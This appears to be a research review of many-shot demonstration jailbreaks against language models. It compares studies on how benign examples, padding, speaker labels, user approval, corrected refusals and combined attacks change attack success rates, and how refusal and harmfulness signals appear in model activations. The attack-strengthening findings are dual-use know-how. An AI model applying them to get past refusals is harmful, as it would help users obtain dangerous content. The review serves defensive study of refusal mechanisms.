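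That result is unusual even for difficult requests, since the many-shot attack in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* succeeded against the same model on most HarmBench requests. The format may have contributed, since Kim and colleagues wrote the examples out as labelled text, whereas Dai and Patel entered them as earlier turns of the conversation. Whatever the cause, harmless text can easily match harmful examples that don't work.

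Dai and Patel provide stronger evidence than Kim and colleagues on the narrower question of whether benign examples can replace harmful ones, because they used no other jailbreak, tested far more requests and controlled for the style of the examples. Kim and colleagues did show that refusal can fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant's behavior in the examples, at least when a malicious instruction is also present.

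### Padding without a jailbreak instruction

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length without a role instruction or any demonstrations. They added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description in AgentHarm, a benchmark in which models carry out harmful tasks with simulated tools.

Padding made refusals more common in GPT-4.1-nano and much less common in Grok 4 Fast. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell as the padding grew, to about 10% according to the abstract but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens, then more often as the padding approached the limit of its context window.

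When a model refused less often, it did not necessarily give more harmful help. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks also fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks dropped from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals.

A long prompt can therefore disrupt refusal without teaching the model anything, but longer prompts don't reliably weaken refusal. In a demonstration jailbreak, the extra text comes before the request, where performance declined more slowly than when the text came after it. Dai and Patel's experiments are a closer test at moderate lengths. Every benign example they added made the prompt longer, yet compliance fell in Llama and Gemma and barely changed in the other two finished models.

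## What formatting and combination with other jailbreaks change

Jailbreak examples have a format as well as a topic. Labels mark the user's and the assistant's lines, and the answers may all open the same way. If the examples teach a single habit of continuing the pattern, a model that picks up their format should also pick up their compliance.

### Changing the speaker labels

Anil and colleagues replaced the usual user and assistant labels with three alternatives. This shifted the curve's intercept considerably but hardly changed its slope, so the model kept learning from added examples at about the same rate. The new labels seemed to strengthen the attack. They suggest that dialogues with these labels were unlike anything in the model's safety training.

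They tried this only on the dataset that pairs innocent questions with abusive replies. Ackerman and Panickssery tested harmful requests as well, and there the labels mattered much more. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B, before giving it any protective training, with the model's own markers and then with made-up labels. Two AI judges rated whether the replies were appropriate:

| Examples | Appropriate replies, usual markers | Appropriate replies, made-up labels |
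|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, first dataset | 54–56% | 99% |
| Harmful answers, second dataset | 71% | 100% |
| Harmful answers, third dataset | 78–79% | 100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% |

Made-up labels stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but the model still insulted users in more than half of its replies.

The two studies disagree less than Ackerman and Panickssery suggest when they say their findings run counter to those of Anil and colleagues. On insults, both studies found that new labels left the slope unchanged (in Llama it was −0.013 with either set of labels), although the new labels made insults less likely in Llama and more likely in Claude. The slope flattened only on harmful requests, which Anil and colleagues did not test with new labels.

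Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that such a small model has trouble understanding unfamiliar labels. That could explain why both kinds of attack became weaker, but it doesn't obviously explain why the insult attack weakened less. One reason may be that the insult attack was already stronger. Still, the made-up labels cut the odds of an insult by a factor of about 16, compared with about 80 for the odds of a harmful answer in the first dataset, though the second figure depends on a single harmful reply in 100.

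Another possibility is that a model can pick up a rude tone from any text in its prompt, but answers harmful requests only if it treats the examples as its own earlier behaviour. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that bad advice affected Gemini only when the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue. It may also help explain why Kim and colleagues' labelled-text examples failed on the same Llama model.

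### How a model works out who is speaking

To find out how the attack survives a change of labels, Anil and colleagues looked at the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside it. They took 1,000 conversations and subtracted the average activation at the user labels from the average at the assistant labels. The result is a direction, v, that points from "user" to "assistant". They could then compare the activation h at any other label with this direction by calculating the cosine similarity:

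cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

A positive value means that the label resembles the usual assistant label, and a negative value means that it resembles the usual user label.

They then replaced the labels in 100 other conversations with unrelated words, such as the names of fruit. Within a few exchanges, each word had come to resemble the usual label for the speaker it marked, whether user or assistant. The usual labels hardly changed over a conversation.

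In a conversation that opened with the assistant speaking, the new labels were reversed at first but became correct later. The model had apparently treated the first speaker as the user until it read more. It must therefore use both what the speakers write and the order in which they speak.

This helps explain why new labels do not stop the attack, but role learning can't account for most of the effect of a long prompt. The model learned the labels within a few exchanges, while the success rate on Claude 2.0 was still rising at 205 examples. Role learning also doesn't explain why the new labels strengthened the attack, since having to learn them should have weakened it slightly.

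The analysis also does not measure whether the model recognises harm. The direction v separates two speakers, and a label can resemble the assistant's whether the line after it contains a recipe or instructions for a crime. Anil and colleagues did not test whether the role signal causes the attack to succeed. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to defend against jailbreaks with a similar signal by adding user and assistant directions to Llama's activations. The additions were either too weak to reduce jailbreaks or so strong that they disrupted the model's normal use of its prompt.

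*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests that writing style can outweigh role markers in determining which role a model assigns to text. The researchers trained classifiers to detect the assigned role, using identical passages wrapped in different role markers so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the classifiers to real conversations. When they marked users' messages as tool output, four models still represented them mainly as user text, with average probabilities of 76–88%. In one conversation with gpt-oss-20b, the model's written reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% when marked as user text.

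A model might therefore register an invented answer as the assistant's just because it reads like one. This fits the Claude results better than the Llama-3.1-8B results, where the labels made a large difference to harmful answers. Size may be the reason, since Ye and colleagues tested models with at least 20 billion parameters and Llama has 8 billion. Their classifiers measure roles and, like Anil's direction, don't show whether a model recognizes harm.

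### Copying the format without complying

Dai and Patel tested whether models pick up format and compliance together. They used 64 examples, half of them harmful, and began every answer with the same short phrase, either neutral or agreeable. They then checked how often the model's own reply began with that phrase.

Llama-3.1-8B copied the neutral opening in 86.9% of its refusals and the agreeable one in 51.5%, so about half of its refusals in the agreeable condition began with an offer to help. Gemma-4-31B copied the agreeable opening in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals.

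These results suggest that the examples don't teach copying and complying as a single habit. Llama copied the neutral opening 86–92% of the time whatever the share of harmful examples, while its compliance rose with that share. Even when only a quarter of the examples were harmful, and Llama refused more often than it did with none, it still copied their format.

Llama's rate of copying the opening stayed high because all 64 examples had it, while its compliance depended on how many of them were harmful. The total-count hypothesis therefore describes how Llama learned the format much better than how it learned to comply.

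Gemma showed the reverse pattern. Its compliance rose by 34–42 points, measured without any added opening, but it copied the neutral opening in at most about 3% of its replies. This is weaker evidence that compliance and copying the format are separate, because Gemma may have learned the format without showing it. Dai and Patel think refusal in Gemma overrides whatever the model learned from the examples, so its refusals keep their usual form.

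Format does have some effect on compliance, however. Adding the agreeable opening to the examples raised compliance by 9–16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19–23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase made Gemma more cautious or disrupted its usual way of answering. These opposite effects would be odd if copying and complying were a single behavior.

Llama's copying is also an example of style imitation, which can lower the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer without making a model more compliant.

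### Combining demonstrations with other jailbreaks

Anil and colleagues found that adding a semantic jailbreak, which works through its meaning, made demonstrations more effective at every length they tested. An optimised suffix, which is text tuned by a search program to weaken refusal, had a large effect when there were no examples and a much smaller one in longer prompts. On HarmBench, combined attacks raised the success rate on Claude 2.0 from 31% to about 40%.

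Combining jailbreaks does not always make them more effective. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested 132 ordered pairs of simple techniques on three models. Most pairs did no better than the stronger technique alone, and the few pairs whose techniques reinforced each other varied from model to model.

### Shared or separate causes

It is tempting to conclude from the HarmBench result that demonstrations and other jailbreaks weaken the same thing. One way to check is to calculate what would happen if they worked independently. A request would then be refused only if both attacks failed, so with separate success rates p₁ and p₂ the combined rate would be:

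p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Demonstrations succeeded 31% of the time, and the best earlier attack on Claude 2.0 succeeded 2% of the time. If the two worked independently, combining them would succeed 1 − 0.69 × 0.98, or about 32%, of the time. The measured rate was higher, at about 40%, as one would expect if both attacks pushed the model towards the same threshold. An attack too weak to work alone could succeed once the demonstrations had brought the model close to complying.

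But separate causes can produce the same excess. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two internal checks detects a problem. An attack that disables only one check achieves nothing, but two attacks that each disable a different check will succeed together. The excess is also uncertain, because with 200 requests the rise from 31% to 40% is only about twice its standard error (treating the two runs as independent samples), and the combined attacks used some methods that the 2% figure does not cover.

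The fading effect of the suffix is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the two attacks exploit the same weakness, but Anil and colleagues suspect that the suffix worked less well because the examples had changed its position in the prompt.

Measurements of model activations give more direct evidence. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared activations for the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, and averaged the differences to get one direction for each type of attack. They then subtracted these directions from the models' activations during attacks that had previously succeeded. The direction from a few-shot attack cut the average success rate across attack types from 100% to between 0% and 7%, depending on the model. The direction from an optimised suffix cut it to 0% in all three models where they tried it. Random directions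 of the same size left it at 57–71%.

Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks may work through a similar mechanism, but the models they tested were small and are now old. More fundamentally, they built the directions only from effective attacks, so the directions may share a component that represents the coming compliance, whatever caused it. Subtracting that component would restore refusal even if the attacks had weakened it in different ways.

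Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, inferring that different jailbreaks rely on different internal mechanisms. They applied 35 attack methods, including many-shot jailbreaking, to 300 harmful requests and trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether each attempt would succeed. The classifiers were at least 70% accurate on methods they had seen in training. On methods left out of training, their accuracy often fell below chance, except in a Mistral model with little safety training. However, a classifier may also fail on a new method because it has learned superficial features of the old ones.

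The two sets of results are compatible if jailbreaks begin differently but end by weakening the same refusal process. Other studies have found that attacks differ in which internal signals they weaken and by how much. In *HARC* (2026), one attack suppressed only a model's refusal signal, another suppressed only its harmfulness signal, and a third suppressed both. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Llama3-8B trained to refuse through several internal directions. An optimised suffix weakened all five measured directions by 10–15%, while two other attacks weakened two of them by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%.

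Neither of these last two comparisons included a demonstration jailbreak. Ball's subtraction experiment suggests that few-shot examples ultimately have much the same effect on the model as other jailbreaks, but it does not show whether they weaken harm recognition in the process.

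## What affirmation, corrected refusals and selected examples add

Attackers can also strengthen a demonstration jailbreak by changing the examples. *PANDAS* tests three changes. One adds approval from the invented user after the assistant's harmful answers. Another adds a refusal, which the user corrects before the assistant answers. The last tailors the mix of topics in the examples to the topic of the target request. Approval and correction add no information about any category of harm, so there is no obvious reason for them to help if demonstrations teach compliance category by category. The choice of topics could show whether examples from the target's own category work best.

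### The overall gain

Ma, Pan and Farahmand built a pool of 2,400 harmful examples, 200 in each of 12 categories. The example questions and target requests all had the same form, and the example answers all had the same layout. This separated topic from format better than Anil's mismatch test did, where the discrimination examples may have differed from the targets in both.

All three changes were applied together to five open models. The table gives judged success on AdvBench. It also shows how much the changes multiplied the odds of success, because a rate of 85% has less room to rise than a rate of 5%.

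| Model | Examples | Ordinary attack | Strengthened attack | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 85.2% | 93.5% | × 2.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 64 | 4.6% | 18.1% | × 4.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 64 | 35.4% | 49.6% | × 1.8 |
| OpenChat-3.6-8B | 64 | 97.1% | 99.2% | × 3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 31.4% | 57.9% | × 3.0 |

These figures come from the final version of the paper. A preliminary version gave different ones, including a rate of 10.6% for the ordinary attack on Qwen, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable.

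The strengthened attack did better on every model, but Qwen still gave no harmful answer to more than four-fifths of the requests. There was almost no gain in a later test on two larger proprietary models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports that, with 32 examples, the changes raised success on AdvBench from 75% to 96% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 10.1% to 10.6% for GPT-4o and from 10.2% to 10.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results on HarmBench were similar for the proprietary models. It's hard to tell whether the examples had any effect on these two models that the changes could strengthen, without knowing how often the models answer the same requests with no examples.

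The two papers also report different results for Qwen on AdvBench. With 32 examples, the ordinary attack has a success rate of 43.5% in the later paper and 3.5% in *PANDAS*, although both used the same judge. A general difference in set-up is unlikely to explain the gap, because their figures for Qwen on HarmBench are nearly identical. The size of the gain on Qwen is therefore uncertain.

### Approval does most of the work

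Ma, Pan and Farahmand tested the changes separately on Llama-3.1-8B. With 64 examples, they found:

| Change to the examples | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Approval | 93.3% | 79.8% |
| Corrected refusals | 86.0% | 76.3% |
| Selected topics | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Approval and corrected refusals | 93.3% | 81.5% |
| All three | 93.5% | 84.8% |

On AdvBench, approval added 8.1 percentage points, selected topics 1.9 and corrected refusals 0.8. AdvBench has 520 requests, so selected topics accounted for ten extra successes and corrected refusals for four. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of each difference is about two points, so only the effect of approval is clearly larger than chance variation. The smaller gains recur with 128 and 256 examples, which makes them a little more credible, but the longest prompts improved very little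 on HarmBench.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand introduced approval to reinforce the pattern of following instructions without adding examples. Going from 64 ordinary examples to 256 raised success on AdvBench by only one point, but adding approval to the 64 raised it by eight. This suggests that approval works differently from extra examples, which had almost stopped helping.

One possible explanation is that approval increases the influence of each example without the drawbacks of a longer prompt. Another is that it makes the invented history more convincing as a real conversation, which would fit Liu and colleagues' results for Gemini, since those also depended on how the prompt presented the examples. Approval is also a sign that the user wanted the harmful answer and liked it. In the Bayesian accounts, that might count as evidence for a harmful mode.

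The result is hardest to explain if examples only make the model treat a category of request as acceptable, since a user's thanks are weak evidence that it is. But this explanation could still be right if approval strengthens each example's effect within its own category. The ordinary mix covered all 12 categories, so most targets would have had some matching examples.

The experiment lacked two useful controls. Neutral remarks of the same length would show whether approval itself matters or whether any reply from the user would have the same effect. Adding approval to benign examples would show whether approval can weaken refusal when the assistant has done nothing harmful. That seems unlikely for Llama-3.1-8B, since benign examples generally strengthened its refusals in Dai and Patel's experiments, but those experiments did not test approval.

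### What a corrected refusal teaches

Corrected refusals had only a small effect on Llama, although they should teach compliance especially directly because they show the assistant abandoning a refusal. Llama may already have learned as much from the other examples, or a few corrections may have had little influence among dozens of ordinary exchanges.

It is also unclear whether the correction matters. In a separate test on 50 AdvBench requests, Ma, Pan and Farahmand placed a refusal before the harmful examples as a defence, with no correction after it. A refusal taken from earlier research lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 70%, but one written in the style of the attack's examples raised it to 88%. They had expected this rise because corrected refusals also helped the attack. But if an uncorrected refusal helps just as much, the model isn't learning from the correction.

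The rise is three requests out of 50 and could easily be chance. The gap between the two refusals is larger, at nine requests. The refusals differed in wording, subject and style, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered.

### When more examples stop helping

The effect of adding examples depended on the target requests. On AdvBench, doubling the number of examples from 64 to 128 left success rates on Llama almost unchanged, at 86.0% for the ordinary attack and 94.4% for the strengthened one. On HarmBench, the same doubling lowered the ordinary attack's success rate from 75.0% to 70.3% and the strengthened attack's from 84.8% to 82.3%. With 256 examples, the rates fell further, to 66.0% and 76.5%. On GLM-4-9B, the strengthened attack's success rate began to decline earlier. It was highest with 32 examples on both collections, and on AdvBench it fell from 51% to 34% by 256 examples.

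Ma, Pan and Farahmand suggest that models of this size may be poor at using information from long prompts, or that developers may have trained them against many-shot attacks of a particular length. On HarmBench, as the ordinary attack went from 64 to 256 examples, the share of replies without a refusal phrase fell by 7.5 points and judged success fell by nine. Most of the decline in success therefore seems to come from more refusals rather than less coherent replies. This fits safety training better than difficulty with long prompts, which would more naturally make success level off. However, phrase matching is a crude way to detect refusals, and the evidence is indirect.

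Either way, the decline is further evidence against the idea that each example has a fixed weight or that length has a steady effect. Approval raised success at every length but didn't prevent the decline.

### Which topics the search selected

If examples only changed how the model treats their own category, the best mix for misinformation requests would consist almost entirely of misinformation examples. *PANDAS* provides a rough test of this. For each of six HarmBench topics, it used a search program to find a mix of the 12 example categories that worked well on Llama-3.1-8B. It left out copyright because ordinary examples already succeeded on nearly all of those requests.

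Ma, Pan and Farahmand report that drawing on several categories remained useful, in line with Anil and colleagues' finding about variety. They also found that two categories, regulated content and sexual content, were often selected across different targets, so the mixes did not simply follow the target's topic. Regulated content may overlap with HarmBench's topics of illegal activity and chemical or biological harm. But none of HarmBench's six topics is specifically about sexual content, and similarity to the target therefore doesn't readily explain why that category was selected so often.

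Some categories may therefore provide strong examples whatever the target. Such an advantage resembles the source effect aᵢ in the statistical model for the missing mismatch experiment, not the exact-match benefit m. Kim and colleagues' results give only limited support for these particular categories having that advantage, since adult content ranked high on Qwen2.5-7B but low on Llama-3.1-70B.

Selecting examples by topic raised success by less than two points on either collection, which suggests that matching examples are not the only ones that matter. With 64 examples spread evenly over 12 categories, each category has about five. A mix concentrated on the target's category would contain many times more matching examples, so if only those mattered, success should rise considerably. There was room for improvement, since ordinary examples still failed on 15% of AdvBench requests and 25%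 of HarmBench requests.

This argument depends on the search finding a concentrated mix if one worked much better. The search might have missed it, because there are more ways to divide examples among 12 categories than a search can try. The small gain also makes the selected mixes a less reliable guide to which topics work best, because when many mixes perform almost equally well, chance differences between runs can determine which one scores highest.

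The categories weren't clearly separate either. Ma, Pan and Farahmand had Llama-3.1-8B sort the requests by their relation to the 12 categories in order to find mixes for AdvBench. The sample answer they supplied treated a question about preventing misinformation on social media as related to most of the categories. Examples from a supposedly different category could therefore still resemble the target.

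The selected topics are thus evidence against the strictest form of the permission account, but they can't replace a controlled mismatch test. They would have been far more useful with the success rate for each target topic when every example came from that topic and when none did.

### Why a successful search says little about ordinary examples

A search keeps whatever examples score well, regardless of why they work. It can show that an effective set exists, but that set may exploit a peculiarity of the model or the scoring method that ordinary examples do not. The search for topic mixes used a proxy for refusal rather than judged harm. On HarmBench with 64 examples, the selected topics raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase by 3.0 points but judged success by only 1.3. Both gains are small, but one would expect this pattern if the search sometimes avoided refusals without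 getting harmful help.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand also tried several placements for approval and for corrected refusals, and reported results for the most successful ones. They chose these using 50 requests that are also in the full AdvBench collection, so the reported gain may be slightly larger than it would be on entirely new requests.

The rule that one success in three attempts is enough also favours variation, especially as each attempt used different examples. Suppose that half of all requests always succeed and the other half never do. One attempt per request gives a success rate of 50%, and so do three. If every request instead succeeds half the time, one attempt still gives 50%, but three give:

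1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 87.5%

A change that merely made success less predictable could therefore look like a stronger attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this effect when they varied the randomness of a model's replies. Success on a single attempt stayed near 20% across most settings, while success on at least one of 49 attempts rose with the randomness. They also got Llama 2 7B to answer 83% of a set of supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak, by asking each one 50 times at high randomness.

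Repeated attempts can't explain the basic effect in *PANDAS*, because three attempts without examples succeeded on only 0.2% of AdvBench requests. Ordinary and strengthened examples were both tested with three attempts, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect, but it doesn't show how much strengthening helps on a single attempt. If all requests were equally difficult, the rise from 85.2% to 93.5% would mean a rise from 47% to 60% per attempt. If requests differed in difficulty, both single-attempt rates would be higher, and the gap could be larger or smaller.

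Two further tests suggest that the effective prompts weren't just lucky arrangements. When Ma, Pan and Farahmand shuffled the examples in ordinary prompts, 75–95% of previously successful prompts worked on Llama, compared with 5–20% of those that had failed. Successful prompts also often worked on other models, in some cases nearly every time. However, successful prompts are likely to contain easier target requests, which would stay easy after shuffling or on another model. The shuffling result doesn't contradict Dai and Patel's finding that order matters, because they mixed harmful examples with benign ones. In the shuffling test all the examples were harmful, so there was always a harmful example next to the target request.

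The same difficulty applies to short prompts. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) made a few examples effective against open models that had resisted them. But they both selected the examples and changed their format, so the result can't be credited to selection alone.

### Attention to earlier examples

To find out how approval and corrected refusals work, Ma, Pan and Farahmand measured the models' attention. For each token, a language model calculates weights that determine how much information it takes from that token and from each earlier one. The weights add up to 1. They divided prompts with 32 examples into segments, roughly one per example, and averaged the weights over all the model's layers and attention heads. Their reference score for segment i is:

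Rᵢ = 1 − Sᵢᵢ

Here Sᵢᵢ is the share of attention that tokens in the segment give to the segment itself, so Rᵢ is the share that goes to everything before it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose through the prompt and levelled off at around 24 examples. Approval raised the score in every later example and in the target request. A corrected refusal caused a sharp rise that gradually faded. Three other models showed similar patterns. Ma, Pan and Farahmand suggest that approval and corrected refusals both make the model focus more on the earlier pattern of following instructions, and that the levelling off may explain why further examples added little.

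But the score would rise and level off even if attention carried no information. Suppose that all segments are equally long and every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. The average score is then approximately:

Rᵢ ≈ (i − 1) · ln(i / (i − 1))

This gives 0.69 for the second segment, 0.93 for the eighth and 0.98 for the 24th. The score rises simply because more text comes before later segments.

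Models also give a lot of attention to tokens that carry little meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of this behaviour, lists the opening tokens of a prompt and strong delimiters among the usual targets. The reference score counts attention to the opening tokens as attention to earlier examples, so part of the score may be unrelated to what those examples contain.

Comparing prompts with and without approval avoids some of these problems, but the changes also affect the score in less interesting ways. Approval refers to the previous answer, so a model would probably attend to that answer. A corrected refusal places a question in one segment and its answer in the next. When the model attends from the answer to the question, the score counts this as attention to an earlier segment, so the sharp rise may come largely from where the segment boundary falls.

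Even a real increase in attention wouldn't show what caused the model to comply. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often didn't correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. Later researchers disputed its methods and conclusion, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) calls the theoretical question unsettled. A direct test would be to reduce the target request's attention to the approving remarks and measure whether the model refuses more often.

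The score also can't show which of the four accounts of what examples teach is right, because it doesn't distinguish attention to an example's topic from attention to its format or to the assistant's compliance. But Ma, Pan and Farahmand's method calculates attention between each pair of segments, so researchers could check whether a target request attends more to examples from its own category than to equally distant examples from other categories.

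## Whether the model still registers the request as harmful

Researchers have examined models' internal activity to find out whether a model that complies with a demonstration jailbreak still registers the request as harmful, because its replies can't show this. If a harm signal remains, a monitor could detect it and block the reply.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Researchers find a harmfulness direction in much the same way as Anil and colleagues found the direction from "user" to "assistant". They average the activations for harmful requests at one layer of the model and subtract the average for harmless ones:

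v = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

They can then score any new activation h by how far it points in that direction:

s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

But safety-trained models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the same subtraction may pick up refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found such a direction in a range of open chat models. Removing it stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The paper acknowledges, though, that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

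Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at a model's mistakes, both harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the model's representations of the harmful requests it answered resembled those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they resembled those of requests the model accepted. The team therefore measured harmfulness at the earlier position and refusal at the later one. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

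When a model was asked whether a harmless request, such as making a cake, could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction to its activations changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction instead left the answer at "No".

The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao and colleagues accept that this direction may mainly produce words associated with refusing. "No" is one of those words, so the model might answer "No" even if its judgement had changed. When they added the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb, the correct answer, "Certainly", also became "No". The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem, since pushing the model towards refusal would not make it answer "Certainly".

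Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. If demonstrations mainly weaken refusal, their effect should therefore spread easily from discrimination to deception, but it could stay within one category if they mainly weaken the model's perception of harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for emergent misalignment after fine-tuning, but they did not test it on demonstrations.

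The choice of layer matters too, because a researcher who measures only a middle layer could easily confuse the harmfulness and refusal directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* found that the two were most alike around layer 12 and much more distinct from about layer 20 to layer 28.

### What the four accounts predict

The four accounts describe what demonstrations teach, but most don't specify whether the model stops recognizing harm or stops acting on it. Their predictions are therefore clearer for the refusal signal than for the harmfulness signal. The table shows what each account predicts for both signals as examples accumulate, assuming that the refusal signal controls the reply.

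| What the examples change | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies with any request | Stays high | Falls for all harmful requests, after harmful or benign examples |
| The model answers harmful requests of every kind | Stays high, or falls in every category | Falls in every category, but only after harmful examples |
| The model accepts one kind of harmful request | Probably falls, but only in the examples' category | Falls only in the examples' category |
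| A longer prompt weakens refusal | Stays high, or becomes less clear as the prompt grows | Falls after any text of the same length |

In its most natural form, the narrow account says that the model comes to represent one kind of request as acceptable. A stable harmfulness signal would count against that version, but it would not rule out one in which the model still registers the request as harmful and has learned that this assistant helps with that kind of request. A fall in the harmfulness signal on matched examples would fit both the narrow account and a broader one, so researchers would also have to measure the signals with mismatched examples to tell the two accounts apart.

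### Evidence from other jailbreaks

Most studies that measure harmfulness and refusal separately have used jailbreaks other than demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. These jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. A detector based on the harmfulness signal flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Much of the information about harm was evidently still present in Qwen2.

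Which signals a jailbreak suppresses depends on the attack. In *HARC*, giving the model an unrestricted persona suppressed only the refusal signal, while disguising the request as a coding task suppressed both the refusal and harmfulness signals. When a third jailbreak reworded the request, the harmfulness signal fell below zero and the refusal signal was active, yet the model complied. A refusal signal at the end of the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal.

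The harmfulness signal returned while the models were writing their answers, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the coding attack. *HARC* measured each attack at the token where the signal peaked, which probably makes the recovery look stronger. A model could also register harm in the text it is writing without having registered it in the request. None of the three attacks used demonstrations.

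Other researchers have concluded that jailbreaks do work by keeping the model from registering harm. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones. Across seven jailbreaks and five models, successful attacks shifted the activations for harmful prompts towards those for safe ones. The paper classes one of the seven as "demonstration-based", but that attack uses a fixed fictional template, not a series of example exchanges.

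The probes that He and colleagues used may also have measured refusal. When they translated the probes' directions into words, they got one set of words associated with agreeing and another with refusing. A jailbreak that only suppressed refusal could therefore cause such a probe to classify a request as "safe".

Ball and colleagues included a few-shot attack, which succeeded on 87–99% of requests, depending on the model. They built a harmfulness direction from 352 harmful requests and harmless versions that kept most of the original wording. In most of their models, effective jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness score. But the jailbreaks that lowered it most were not clearly the most successful, though one might expect them to be if jailbreaks worked mainly by keeping the model from recognizing harm.

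They knew that a direction measured at the end of the instruction might reflect refusal, so they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens in the request. This was a sensible check, but averaging doesn't remove refusal from the signal. They also treated the few-shot attack as a single type of jailbreak, and didn't track the score as examples accumulated or compare matched and mismatched topics.

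### Measurements as examples accumulate

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* provides the closest evidence on demonstration attacks. It placed the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples and recorded the activation at the final token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It then plotted these activations on two axes chosen to capture the main differences among harmful and benign prompts presented on their own.

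With one example, the request was mostly in the harmful region. It moved steadily towards the benign region as the number of examples grew, and with 16 it was entirely on the benign side. The accounts based on accumulating evidence would predict this gradual change.

We would expect this drift if refusal weakened while the model's recognition of harm stayed the same. The study measured activations at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that they reflect refusal more than harmfulness, and its axes don't separate the two. The drift therefore doesn't show that the model stopped seeing the request as harmful.

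The model may still refuse a request that falls on the benign side. The paper's highest reported success rate for the many-shot attack against Qwen on HarmBench is 39.5%, even with far more than 16 examples. The request used to measure the drift may have been unusually easy, or the axes may miss something that still leads the model to refuse.

In their persona experiments, which used up to 128 examples, Bigelow and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Their formula gives the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona:

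log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The constant b reflects how likely the behaviour is at the start, and a, γ and α are fitted to the model's answers. Steering shifts the starting point, and each additional example adds less evidence than the one before.

For example, if b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the persona reaches a probability of 50% after 64 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers this number to 36, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 100. In the experiments, the predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97.

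The effects of examples and steering can therefore be added, but this doesn't prove that examples move the activations in the same direction as steering, because two separate causes can both raise the odds of an answer. Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering directions calculated from prompts with several examples had less effect than directions calculated from a single question, after scaling them to the same length. This result is surprising if examples simply strengthen the steering direction, and the researchers say it needs further work.

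The models only had to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about themselves, not help with a harmful request, so the study doesn't show whether a model still recognizes harm when it complies.

The two clusters that Zhang and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL-8B don't separate harmfulness from refusal either, because a model could recognize harm equally well in both.

No study appears to have measured whether a model recognizes the target request as harmful when the examples come from a different category. It is therefore unclear whether models recognized the harm in cases where mismatched examples succeeded.

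### How false examples take effect in late layers

Research on ordinary classification tasks shows how a model might represent the right answer internally and still follow bad examples. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 language models examples with either correct labels or consistently wrong ones, such as every positive review labelled negative. To see what answer a model would have given at an earlier layer, they applied its final decoding step to that layer's activations, a method called the logit lens.

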